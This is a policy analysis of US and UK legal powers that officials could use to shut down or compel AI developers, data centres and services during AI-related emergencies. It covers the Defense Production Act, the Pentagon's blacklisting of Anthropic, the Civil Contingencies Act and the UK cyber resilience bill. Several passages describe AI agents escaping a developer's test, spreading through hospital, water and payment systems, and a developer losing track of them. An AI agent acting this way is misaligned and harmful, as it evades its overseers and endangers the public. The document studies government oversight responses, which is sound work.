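Officials might have shortened the nine-day search for the source of July's attack on Hugging Face by using Section 705 to make every large developer check its running agents and report within a day. A one-off demand about a specific attack would avoid the objection to indefinite reporting. The likely counterargument comes from Ball and Frazier, who see Title VII as a set of provisions for administering the rest of the Act, with an information power meant for finding weak points in supply chains. They doubt that this power could make a company hand over a model for testing. A demand for logs and account records after an attack is more modest, but the government would still need to connect it to defence needs that the Act covers.

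Information alone would not stop the agents, but a developer that discovered its own system was responsible would probably shut it down without waiting for an order, as OpenAI did.

### The Pentagon's threat to use the Act

In February 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic in a dispute over contract terms. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the military on condition that nobody used them for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use them for any lawful purpose.

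According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's executives on 24 February and gave them until 5pm on 27 February to agree. If they refused, he said, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work. Alternatively, he might use the DPA to designate it essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats implied opposite judgements about whether the government should use Anthropic's products. Anthropic refused on 26 February, and Hegseth chose to blacklist the company.

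The threat set off a debate about what Title I could make an AI company do. Rozenshtein, who later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, argued that the answer depends on what the government demands. If it wants the existing model without the contractual restrictions, officials can argue that the product stays the same and only the terms of sale change. The allocation power supports their argument because it lets the president set conditions. Anthropic could answer that its restrictions are part of the service and that it sells nobody a version without them. The regulations allow a company to reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not accept its regular terms, but the Commerce Department can override both exceptions. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who has studied how the Act applies to AI, thought neither side had "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thought the breadth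 of the allocation language arguably favoured the government.

An order to retrain Claude without its built-in safeguards would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, has written that Congress would need to say clearly that companies must supply things they do not ordinarily make, and it hasn't. FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security take the broader view that companies can be made to accept contracts for such things. The government could also cite the Act's definition of services, which includes developing critical technology. Rozenshtein compared such an order to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A judge in New York refused one of those requests, although the FBI relied on a much weaker statute. An order to retrain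 also raises an unsettled free speech question, since a company's choices about how its model responds might count as expression.

Ordering a company to stop supplying a model it already makes raises a different problem. The words "allocate" and "to such extent" might cover cutting the supply to zero. But Congress barred the use of Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless the president finds that the material is scarce and essential to national defence. That hardly describes a harmful AI model, which is dangerous partly because it is easy to copy. Government lawyers could argue that a model is a service, to which this limit does not apply. A court would then have to decide whether Congress had left services almost unprotected.

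The strongest case for using Title I in the security scenario would probably be a presidential order directing a data centre to stop running the agents and give the capacity to hospitals trying to restore their systems. That would resemble traditional rationing. An order simply to switch off a model for every American would have little precedent, and after the tariff ruling a court would probably want clearer words from Congress.

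Rozenshtein expected a company that received a DPA order to comply under protest and ask a court to suspend the order, which judges can sometimes do within days. He also thought Hegseth might not need to win in court, because a credible threat alone could change what companies did.

It is also unclear whether Title I is still in force. The Act's main powers were due to expire at the end of September 2026. On 8 October, the Energy Department announced up to $150 million for oil refineries under Title III, which covers subsidies and loans (*Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026). This suggests that the administration believed it still had authority under the Act, but it does not prove that Congress renewed Title I. A company that received a compulsory order now would have good reason to ask which law had extended the power, and until when.

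### Blacklisting Anthropic

After Anthropic refused Hegseth's terms, the administration used its power as a customer. On 27 February, a little over an hour before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Several agencies began ending their use of Claude the same day.

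Hegseth's ban on commercial activity could have made Claude unavailable to everyone if companies had followed it literally, because Anthropic depends on computing power from Amazon and Google, which also sell cloud services to the Pentagon. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised the ban.

The formal designation, dated 3 March, had two legal bases (Mayer Brown, 2026). Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from contracts for national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or to command troops. Just Security described it as a way to override the usual contracting process to protect the military's most sensitive systems. Section 4713 of title 41, which comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, lets agencies exclude suppliers from a wider range of technology purchases. Suppliers must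 bring challenges under the 2018 Act directly to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, according to *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026). Anthropic therefore filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one in that court and one in San Francisco.

In the San Francisco case, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled on 27 August that they were unlawful. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it. She also held that section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage by an adversary, so it did not cover a company that openly insisted on particular contract terms. The Pentagon had at first argued that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. But undisputed evidence showed that the company could not access or alter a model once the military had deployed it,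 and that the Pentagon tested each new version before using it.

The procedure was also defective. The law required Hegseth to consider less intrusive measures, and Lin found no sign that he had. The regulations assigned the risk assessment to the Pentagon's intelligence chief, but the four-page assessment was written by the official negotiating the contract with Anthropic. On 4 March, the day after the designation, that official emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

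Lin held that due process required the government to tell Anthropic its reasons and let it respond before imposing the designation, because officials had shown no urgent need to act first. She accepted that real urgency could justify a hearing afterwards, as when the government freezes a suspected terrorist group's money before the group can move it. Such urgency was harder to show in Anthropic's case, where Hegseth had allowed the Pentagon up to six months to stop using Claude. In the security scenario, officials could probably show it for an order in the first few hours.

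The appeals court in Washington was more deferential. In April it refused to suspend the designation under section 4713. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military procurement during an active conflict. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to see Claude's continued integration into its systems as a national security risk (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority considered it the secretary's job to balance the risks of a new technology.

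Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice by Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The rulings concern different statutes, so they do not formally contradict each other, but the judges had very different ideas of what counts as a risk. Katsas said at the hearing that the model might not do what the government wanted, and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". This is a reasonable worry about using any large AI model in a war, but a weaker reason for excluding Anthropic in particular, since the government conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier than other models of the same kind. Thayer (2026) made a better case for the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that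 commanders face uncertainty when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses of something they depend on. The Pentagon could have dealt with that uncertainty by switching to another supplier, which Anthropic had offered to help it do.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. After the August ruling, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal that decision too.

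Even a valid designation would not let the president cut off ordinary users' access to a model. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers told the San Francisco court that the section 3252 designation did not stop military contractors from using Claude for other work. A designation can still put heavy financial pressure on a company, and Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would have cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. But that pressure would take months to work, and the president would need the agents off the network the same day.

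### Orders that bind only federal agencies

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, can respond to a serious threat within hours by issuing an emergency directive that tells civilian federal agencies what to do with their own systems. These directives do not cover the systems of the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies. In December 2020, after hackers had hidden malicious code in SolarWinds' Orion software, CISA told agencies to disconnect or power down affected versions immediately and report back by noon the next day. It could only advise the thousands of private organisations using the same software to do the same.

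In the security scenario, CISA could therefore order the Treasury or the Department of Veterans Affairs to disconnect from a compromised AI service. It could not order a private hospital to disconnect, or the developer to stop running the model. Its orders do not bind most American hospitals, banks and power companies.

CISA can at least offer these organisations help. Ball and Frazier pointed to its power to draw on a response fund when a significant cyber incident is under way or likely to happen imminently. The money can pay for finding intruders, analysing malicious software and protecting networks. Ball and Frazier suggested that a new model with strong hacking abilities might meet the test, so that CISA could start helping defenders before anyone used the model in an attack. That seems optimistic, because the law requires a specific incident to be imminent, and officials cannot tell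 from a capable model's release who will misuse it or when.

### The limits of asking

Ball and Frazier mainly proposed that developers voluntarily give the Commerce Department's AI testing centre two or three weeks with a new model before release, so that CISA could warn those at risk. They thought developers would agree because no company would want to have skipped a federal test shortly before a wave of attacks. That incentive is strongest before a release and weaker when the government wants a company to stop research that might put the company ahead of its competitors.

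The December 2026 request to pause cryptography research was of this harder kind. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep further work within a small team that coordinated with the agency. In a joint reply, the companies said that the weaknesses they had found posed no immediate threat to the public. They announced restricted access to the findings but no pause. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

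The companies may have done enough, because restricting access deals with the most immediate danger, which is that someone uses the findings before banks and other organisations can replace weak encryption. But the government had no evident way to verify the restrictions, and it could not penalise a company for declining the rest of the request. Two companies' restraint also would not prevent a university or a Chinese laboratory from finding the same weaknesses. The NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a request for secrecy is meant to give defenders time or to preserve something the agency could use.

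Export controls might limit what the companies could share with foreign staff, and the president might obtain more information through a section 705 demand, if that power is still in force. But a compulsory order forbidding American researchers to do or publish mathematics would face a serious First Amendment challenge.

Rival companies that agree to stop a line of research risk breaking antitrust law. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims if they follow a voluntary agreement approved by the government. Congress exempted this section from the Act's expiry date. The Institute for Law & AI suggested that AI developers could use such an agreement to pause or slow the training of larger models, and the same protection might cover a pause in code-breaking research. However, the procedure is slow. During the pandemic, FEMA published its agreement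 on medical supplies in August 2020, five months after Trump declared a national emergency.

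## What could UK ministers do under the Civil Contingencies Act?

Part 2 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* lets UK ministers make emergency regulations, which are temporary laws that can do nearly anything an Act of Parliament can do and that take effect before Parliament has voted on them. On paper, ministers have far broader power than a US president, who could switch off an AI model for Americans only by stretching a statute that Congress wrote for another purpose. No UK government has ever made emergency regulations under Part 2, so no court has ruled on the limits of the power. Part 2 does not mention software, data centres or AI, so government lawyers would have to work out from its general wording how it applied to either scenario.

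### Would an AI shock count as an emergency?

The definition of an emergency in section 19 covers war, terrorism and serious damage to the environment, but the part most relevant to AI is serious damage to human welfare. An event threatens human welfare only if it involves or may cause at least one of eight harms: loss of life, illness or injury, homelessness, damage to property, and disruption to communications, transport, health services or "a supply of money, food, water, energy or fuel".

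The security scenario easily passes this test, because AI agents in hospital, water and payment systems would disrupt several of the listed services and could kill people. Ministers would not need to know who had launched the agents or from which country. They would find it harder to act against a dangerous model that nobody had yet misused, because an emergency must have occurred, be occurring or be "about to occur". A jailbreak like the one in Fable 5 shows only that someone might cause harm at some point.

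It is much more doubtful that the Act covers the economic scenario. The government's 2003 draft bill would also have covered serious threats to the country's political, administrative or economic stability. The government dropped those words after a joint committee of MPs and peers scrutinised the draft, so ministers would now have to fit an economic shock into the list of eight harms.

The most obvious ground for using the Act is disruption to a supply of money. The Act lists money alongside food, water, energy and fuel, which suggests that the phrase refers to something people need and suddenly cannot get. It would probably cover a failure of card payments, or banks being unable to pay out deposits. Part 2 also lists protecting the activities of banks among the purposes of emergency regulations, which supports this reading. But a fall in AI companies' share prices does not stop people from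 getting their money. Workers who lose their jobs lose income, but a court might well see that as the end of a contract rather than a disrupted supply.

An economic shock would count as disruption to communications only if it took services down, for example because a bankrupt cloud company stopped running systems that phone networks relied on. Mass layoffs could also cause homelessness and illness. The Act requires only that an event "may cause" them, so on a literal reading a severe enough wave of layoffs could qualify as an emergency. But most of that harm would take months to appear, which would give Parliament time to pass an ordinary law.

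Ministers can extend the list by order if both Houses approve a draft first. They could use this procedure now to add disruption to cloud computing or to the supply of credit, but not to restore the dropped words on economic stability, because an addition must name a supply, system, facility or service.

Official guidance sets a higher threshold for using these powers than the Act does. According to the Institute for Government, the guidance reserves them for the most serious of three categories of emergency, such as a major natural disaster or a Chernobyl-scale industrial accident. An attack that disabled one hospital group would fall well short of that threshold.

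### Urgency and the state of existing law

Under section 21, new rules must also be necessary to prevent, control or mitigate the emergency, and the need for them must be urgent. Ministers can treat new rules as necessary even where an existing power might be enough, if using that power would risk serious delay, if it might not be effective enough, or if they cannot establish in time whether it applies.

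That last provision could matter a lot for AI. Days after the US order of June 2026 took Fable 5 offline, lawyers were still arguing about whether using a chatbot counts as an export. British ministers facing a similar doubt could make emergency regulations instead of relying on an old law that might not apply. Emergency regulations would be hard to justify, however, if a minister or regulator already had a clear and adequate power over the data centre or network concerned.

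Ministers could easily show urgency while AI agents were spreading, and fairly easily if banks were about to run out of cash on a Sunday night. It would be much harder to show for layoffs that continued over several weeks.

### Who makes the regulations?

The King normally makes emergency regulations by Order in Council, on ministers' advice. If arranging an Order would cause serious delay, section 20 allows the prime minister, any secretary of state or the Treasury's commissioners to make the regulations. "Serious delay" means a delay that might cause serious damage or seriously obstruct efforts to prevent it, so one minister could probably make the regulations during a fast-moving attack.

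The minister must begin the regulations with a statement describing the emergency and declaring that the minister is satisfied that the conditions are met and that the measures are appropriate, proportionate and compatible with human rights. Moosavian, Walker and Blick (2021), in *Coronavirus Legislative Responses in the UK*, broadly defend the Act but criticise it for not expressly requiring the minister's belief on these points to be reasonable.

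*The Amber Book* (2025), the government's crisis manual, assigns most national emergencies to a lead department responsible for the subject. The Cabinet Office coordinates the response to the most severe crises through meetings in its briefing rooms (COBR). Before emergency regulations are made, the lead department must check that existing powers are not enough, draft the text, have the government's legislative drafters review it and get COBR's agreement. It must also consult ministers in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland if the regulations apply there, unless a senior minister decides that there is no time.

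An attack on hospitals, water and payments would involve several departments. If it is unclear which should lead, the Cabinet Office advises the prime minister and can run the response in the meantime. Officials could perhaps complete these steps within hours if they already had draft regulations. Otherwise, they would have to write regulations for disconnecting computers while still identifying which ones were involved.

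The Act also requires ministers to appoint a coordinator for each English region where the regulations apply, and one each for Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Regulations covering the whole UK would need 12 coordinators. Organising the response by region makes some sense for a flood but very little for an attack through cloud servers. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act Post-Implementation Review 2022* (2022) recommended abolishing the English role because the regional government offices it was designed around had closed in 2010. The requirement is still in the Act.

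### Could ministers switch off a data centre?

If the Act's conditions are met, ministers could almost certainly order a data centre in the UK to disconnect a particular customer. Regulations under section 22 can prohibit specified activities, override other statutes, and requisition or destroy property. They can also give a minister power to issue orders in writing or orally, so a minister could order the disconnection by phone. That order would be legally binding, whereas the call US officials made to Anthropic in June apparently was not. Ministers could also require every AI company operating in Britain to check its running agents and report back the same day.

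A disconnection order would have to be in "due proportion" to the danger, so an order covering particular accounts or machines would be easier to defend in court than one closing the whole data centre. If the operator could not tell which machines were running the agents, ministers would have a better case for shutting the whole site for a few hours.

Under section 23, regulations cannot conscript anyone into military service, ban strikes, change criminal procedure, or amend the Human Rights Act or Part 2 itself. An operator that disobeyed the regulations would commit an offence carrying a maximum of three months in prison, compared with 20 years for wilfully breaking US export controls. A large company might accept that risk, but ministers could also requisition the site. The Act allows requisition without compensation, although an owner that received nothing could argue that this breached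 its right to property.

Ministers could use a smaller power in Part 1 of the Act while lawyers were drafting emergency regulations. In urgent cases, a minister can issue a written direction requiring councils, emergency services and health bodies to carry out their own functions to prevent or limit an emergency. The direction lasts up to 21 days and does not need a vote in Parliament. Ministers could use it to make hospitals activate their backup plans, but not to give orders to an AI developer or a private data centre.

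### A model hosted abroad

Ministers could do much less about a model running on servers in Virginia. The emergency may begin abroad, but emergency regulations apply only in the parts of the UK they name and in some surrounding waters. An American company with no staff or property in Britain could ignore the regulations.

Ministers would have to act at the British end of the connection. They could forbid British organisations to use the model, or require internet providers to block the addresses through which people and programs reach it. A block might work quite well against agents on British machines that depend on a model abroad, because each agent has to keep sending requests to the model to decide what to do next. But the agents might find another route. A broad block could also disable services unrelated to the attack, because many British businesses reach AI models through other companies'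 products. Like any shutdown, a block would also take the model away from defenders and miss any copies that attackers had downloaded.

To have the model itself switched off, ministers would need help from the developer or the US government.

### What ministers could do about layoffs

If an economic shock qualified, the regulations could in principle limit bank withdrawals, halt evictions or even forbid some dismissals. A ban on dismissals would be hard to defend as proportionate, because it would force companies to keep paying for work they no longer needed when their income might be collapsing. Ministers could not stop workers from striking over AI, however disruptive the strike.

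The regulations could also set the rules for a wage subsidy, but the Act requires ministers' spending under it to come from money provided by Parliament. A subsidy would also need to last for months, but emergency regulations last for 30 days at most.

### Seven days and thirty days

Ministers must lay emergency regulations before Parliament as soon as is reasonably practicable. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them. If either House is away and not due back within five days, its Speaker must recall it. Even approved regulations expire 30 days after ministers made them, although ministers can make new ones and start the process again.

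Because both Houses must approve the regulations, peers could end an AI shutdown within about a week by withholding approval. The two Houses can also agree to amend the regulations, which Parliament can't usually do with delegated legislation. For example, they might keep an order against an AI system in force but exempt hospitals that relied on it.

These limits suit a disconnection order reasonably well. Unlike US officials in June, British ministers would have to describe the emergency publicly and win two votes within days. But those votes would be on the regulations, and the Act does not require ministers to lay each order they give under them before Parliament. An order phoned to a data centre could remain secret unless the regulations required disclosure.

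Courts can intervene at any point. The Act treats emergency regulations as subordinate legislation under the Human Rights Act, even if they override a statute. Judges can therefore quash them for breaching human rights, which they can't do to an Act of Parliament.

### Why ministers did not use the Act in 2020

On 27 February 2020, the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, then the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit, advised against relying on Part 2 for Covid-19, even though the disease clearly threatened lives and health services. Its main doubt, set out in a paper published as the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Covid-19 and the Civil Contingencies Act (2004)* (2025), was whether the need was urgent enough. Officials expected about eight weeks' notice of the pandemic's peak, which was enough time to pass a bill, and the Act's guidance said that ministers must use a fast-tracked bill if they could.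 A court might therefore strike down regulations made under Part 2 and leave the government without powers in the middle of the outbreak.

The paper also counted the repeated votes in Parliament as a drawback, especially because some might fall during a recess. The outbreak would last for months, so ministers would probably need a new Act anyway. The first use of Part 2 might also look like "an overreaction or failure to prepare".

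Ministers gave simpler versions of this in public. Jacob Rees-Mogg, then Leader of the Commons, said in March 2020 that the government had known about the problem too early for it to count as an emergency. In November, Prime Minister Boris Johnson said the Act could not apply where other powers existed, and that public health law already provided them.

Moosavian and colleagues reject both explanations. Nothing in the Act excludes foreseeable emergencies, and Part 1 exists to make public bodies plan for them. Existing powers don't automatically rule out emergency regulations either, since ministers can also consider whether those powers would be effective enough. An MP told the Commons that the Speaker's lawyer considered the Act "absolutely appropriate for the current emergency". A Commons committee report, *Parliamentary Scrutiny of the Government’s handling of Covid-19*, also records evidence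 that the pandemic was a suitable time to use the Act.

The text of the Act favours the critics. The preference for a fast-tracked bill comes from the guidance, while section 21 compares emergency regulations only with existing legislation. Johnson's point was more reasonable by November, when public health law had supported lockdowns for months. The secretariat's caution also made some sense in February. But a month later ministers brought in the first English lockdown through an urgent procedure with no prior vote, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that nothing was urgent enough for Part 2.

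The argument that eight weeks' notice leaves time to pass a bill would not apply to AI agents that spread in an afternoon. A challenger could still argue that ministers should have waited for a bill, because Parliament passed the 2025 steel Act in one day. But a cyberattack can do a lot of damage in a day, and MPs need several hours just to reach Westminster.

### Are the safeguards too strict?

Some critics think the conditions make Part 2 close to useless. Mason (2026), in *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State*, argues that it is inadequate for a major war because ministers cannot use it to introduce conscription, create serious criminal offences or ban strikes. These limits would matter little for an order to disconnect a data centre.

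Mason's other criticism is more relevant to AI. Drawing on earlier work by Walker, he argues that politicians avoid the Act because they dislike admitting that a crisis is beyond their control and do not want to submit to the Act's checks. Lent (2020), in *We have special legislation to cope with crises like Covid*, also suggested that the emphasis on scrutiny may have put ministers off. If so, strict safeguards can leave the public less protected, because ministers will use another law with weaker safeguards.

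The argument for the conditions in Part 2 is that Parliament could hardly have given ministers the power to rewrite almost any statute overnight without them. When a minister complained in 2020 that 30 days was too short, Moosavian and colleagues answered that the short limit was meant to keep the government continually accountable. The Cabinet Office's 2022 review took much the same view, calling the conditions "deliberately stringent" and recommending no change to the emergency powers. In the review's consultation, 77% of those who answered the relevant question opposed changing the conditions. Only 214 people and organisations responded to the section on the Act, many of them from local emergency planning, so this is weak evidence of what the wider public thinks.

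Weakening the conditions for using Part 2 would not necessarily make ministers choose it, since another law might still be more convenient. Making the checks similar across these laws could work better. In a Lords debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Covid-19 and the Use and Scrutiny of Emergency Powers* (2022), a member of the Constitution Committee said that if the Act was impractical in the pandemic, ministers should have voluntarily accepted comparable scrutiny of the laws they did use.

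The Covid-19 Inquiry has since recommended that the government consider a more limited role for Part 2, as an interim framework early in a serious emergency until Parliament passes a more specific law with suitable safeguards. This would suit the security scenario well. Ministers could disconnect the affected systems on the first day, seek approval within the week, and use the rest of the 30 days to pass a bill if the danger continued. This approach also largely answers the secretariat's complaint that ministers would need a new Act anyway, because the purpose of the regulations would be to give Parliament time to write one.

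The government asked for views on this recommendation from 14 July to 4 October in the Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026). It repeated that it typically relies on emergency laws written for particular sectors, such as energy and water, because these laws are more precise and already familiar to the people who must follow them. It also asked whether the conditions for using Part 2 were still appropriate, but none of its three questions on emergency powers mentioned AI. The government promised to respond within 12 weeks of the closing date, by 27 December 2026.

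## Which other UK powers reach AI systems and the services that use them?

Ministers would rather use sector-specific emergency laws than the Civil Contingencies Act, but they have no such law for a major cyberattack. In February 2024 the US said that Chinese state hackers had got inside American water, energy and transport networks. *Power to direct regulated entities*, a UK government policy paper last updated in March 2026, says that if the same thing happened in Britain, ministers would have no legal power to direct the affected companies. The government hopes to create that power through the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill. In the security scenario, it would be the most obvious power for a minister to use.

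As of 5 December 2026 the bill was not in force. It had not received Royal Assent, and the two Houses were still settling their last differences. The government had introduced it in the Commons on 12 November 2025 (Northern Ireland Assembly, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes*, 2025). On 24 November 2026 MPs considered the Lords' changes and rejected one of them by 260 votes to 98 (Ayes and Noes, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). Peers were due to respond on 7 December (Business Quarter, *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges*, 2026).

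Royal Assent could follow quickly if peers give way, but ministers would still have to make regulations to bring the power to direct companies into force. The government plans to first make separate regulations on how to calculate a company's turnover for fines. Ministers might therefore be unable to use the power if an attack came in the first weeks after Royal Assent.

### Who would have to obey

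The bill extends the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 (the NIS Regulations), which require certain organisations to protect their computer systems and report serious incidents. The regulations already cover drinking water, transport, energy, health and digital infrastructure, along with online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing services.

The bill would add three groups. It would cover medium-sized and large managed service providers, which run or monitor other organisations' IT. It would also cover companies that control large flows of electricity to smart appliances, and data centres above certain thresholds, as a minister told the Lords in a July debate reproduced by Westminster Brief. As introduced, the bill set the data centre threshold at one megawatt of computing load, or ten megawatts for a site that serves only its owner. Any site that runs a frontier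 model for the public would easily exceed that.

Regulators could also designate a "critical supplier", a company whose failure would disrupt the services that depend on it.

Most of the public sector is outside the bill (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). Ministers can instruct their own departments without a statute, so this gap matters most for councils. Most small digital and managed service providers are also exempt, and banks' technology suppliers come under separate powers.

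The bill does not list AI developers as a category. In August, Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones tabled an amendment to find out whether the bill's definition of a digital service already included AI models and agents (UK Parliament, *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee*, 2026). A company that sells access to a model over the internet might count as a cloud provider, but one that publishes a model for anyone to download probably wouldn't. Peers still had to ask whether the definition covered AI nine months after the bill's introduction, so government lawyers could struggle to answer that question early in an attack.

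This uncertainty would matter less if the agents were running in Britain. The minister could direct the data centre hosting them to cut off the customer responsible, and direct hospitals and water companies to disconnect from the affected service, without first settling whether the developer was covered.

### Directions to companies

A minister could give a company a direction only if a compromise of a relevant computer system, or the threat of one, created a risk to national security. The direction would also have to be necessary and proportionate in the interests of national security.

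The first condition suits the security scenario well because it does not depend on who caused the compromise. The government's example involves a hostile state hiding in a network, but AI agents that escaped from a company's test could also meet the condition. An attack on one hospital group might not meet it, because the attack could endanger patients without threatening national security. Layoffs or a market fall would not meet it unless they compromised a computer system.

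The direction would tell the company what to do or stop doing, and by when. The minister must first consult the company and any other relevant parties, unless the minister considers that doing so would be contrary to national security. Officials could probably rely on this exception if a warning might leak to an attacker. It is less clear that urgency alone would be enough, though consulting one company might take only a phone call.

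Parliament would not vote on a direction. The minister must lay a copy before Parliament, but can withhold it if publication would be contrary to national security or would unreasonably harm someone's commercial interests. The minister could forbid a company from disclosing information about a direction. Emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act, by contrast, need approval from both Houses within a week.

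MPs have already disagreed about how Parliament could check a secret direction. On 10 February 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked the minister to confirm that Parliament would have some way to scrutinise directions even where the government had redacted them, and the minister said yes. Two weeks later Spencer raised a point of order about that answer and mentioned a letter that members had since received (Parallel Parliament, 2026). A company can ask a court to review a direction, but a data centre operator told to disconnect one customer may have little reason to do so, and the customer may not know that the direction exists.

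The maximum fine for a business that disobeys is £17 million or 10% of its turnover, whichever is higher, plus up to £100,000 a day if it keeps refusing. For a body that is not a business, the maximum is £17 million plus the same daily amount. Withholding information or breaking a secrecy condition could lead to a fine of up to £10 million, or £50,000 a day.

These sums would worry most British companies, but perhaps not the British subsidiary of a large American one. The government intends to presume that only the turnover of the company that received the direction counts, though its regulations will list factors that could bring in the rest of the group's turnover. Enforcement would also be slower than issuing the direction, because the minister must notify the company of the suspected breach and consider its reply before confirming the breach and imposing a fine. If a data centre refused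 to disconnect the agents on the first night, ministers might do better to make emergency regulations, under which they could requisition the site.

Some peers wanted the bill to include an explicit power to shut down AI systems and data centres, but their amendments failed.

### Banning a supplier

In August the government proposed a further power that could do more about foreign models. Woollacott (2026), in *UK gov floats new essential services measures*, described it as a potential ban on buying from risky vendors. It would let ministers restrict what British essential services buy, whether or not the supplier has staff or property in the UK. For example, officials could keep a model hosted in the US or China out of power stations if they thought it was unsafe, without needing its developer to obey them.

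A ban of this kind works best before an attack. Once a hospital has built its records system around a model, it needs time to replace that model, and a sudden ban could cause the disruption that the minister wanted to prevent. A ban would also not stop agents that attack the hospital from outside.

### Directions to regulators

The bill would also let the minister direct some of the regulators that enforce the NIS Regulations. Under a similar test, the direction must be necessary for national security and proportionate to the risk. The UK government's *Power to direct regulators* lists five regulators the minister could direct: the Civil Aviation Authority, Ofcom (communications), Ofgem (energy), the Drinking Water Quality Regulator for Scotland and the Information Commission. The minister could not direct regulators that are part of other government departments or the devolved governments.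 In England this excludes the health department, which is the regulator for hospitals. The minister could ask a colleague to act there, but Scottish or Welsh ministers could refuse a similar request.

The minister would be expected to consult the regulator first and must lay a copy of the direction before Parliament, with similar exceptions for security and commercial harm.

The government mostly expects to use this power to make regulators update their guidance when the threat rises, for example after a hostile state invades an ally. Updating guidance would take too long to help against agents already in the network. But the government could also direct a regulator to collect information from its sector. Ofcom could ask every large data centre in Britain whether it was hosting the agents, which might shorten a search like the one that took nine days in July.

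The bill's reporting rules would help less with such a search. A regulated company would have to notify its regulator within 24 hours of becoming aware of a serious incident and send a fuller report within 72 hours, with copies to the National Cyber Security Centre. The rules would also cover some incidents that had not yet disrupted a service. But the deadlines would run only from when the company became aware, and in July OpenAI was slow to notice what its agents had done.

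### The AI agent clause

The July attack showed that a developer can lose track of its own agents, and by October the government wanted the bill to deal with this. In a written statement on 12 October, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that ministers were considering how to cover loss of control over AI and how companies should report near misses. The same day, the Cabinet Office warned in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that an incident involving AI agents could develop faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments usually plan for. The government tabled a new clause on 19 October, and the Lords agreed to it on 26 October.

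The clause would let ministers set up investigations where someone may have lost control of an AI agent. Investigators could receive powers to enter premises and test systems. According to Smith (2026) in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the government could also require developers to test their own models and penalise those that refused.

Such powers could have made a difference in July, because METR's investigation of OpenAI depended on the company's consent. A British investigator with a legal right of entry would not need consent and could choose which systems to test. That right would be useful at an AI company's London office or in a British data centre, but it would not extend to OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco.

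Ministers could not use the clause as soon as the bill became law. It leaves key definitions to later regulations, and the government must consult on each measure and win a vote in Parliament before it takes effect. Lord Clement-Jones proposed a minimum of eight weeks for public consultations on other regulations under the bill. If the consultation on the first AI measure took eight weeks, the measure probably could not take effect before spring 2027, even if the bill became law in December and officials began at once.

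The delay is serious because officials need to know what an agent is doing in order to contain it, as well as to learn lessons months after an incident. Narayan said the government must be able to establish quickly what has gone wrong. In October, departments were still working out how to respond when agents cause serious harm. Ministers could shorten the wait by consulting on draft regulations now.

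### Too broad or too narrow?

Smith's main complaint is that the clause, through the critical supplier rule, would give the government power over AI companies anywhere in the world. If an energy company or data centre uses a foreign model, a regulator might designate the model's developer as a critical supplier, which would bring the developer under the bill. Smith also complains that the government introduced such a large change at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving Parliament about one day to examine it.

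The government presents the clause as narrow. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the clause's stated purpose is to help officials understand how AI security incidents happen and stop them from recurring. Each measure also requires consultation and a vote, so critics can object before any company has to comply.

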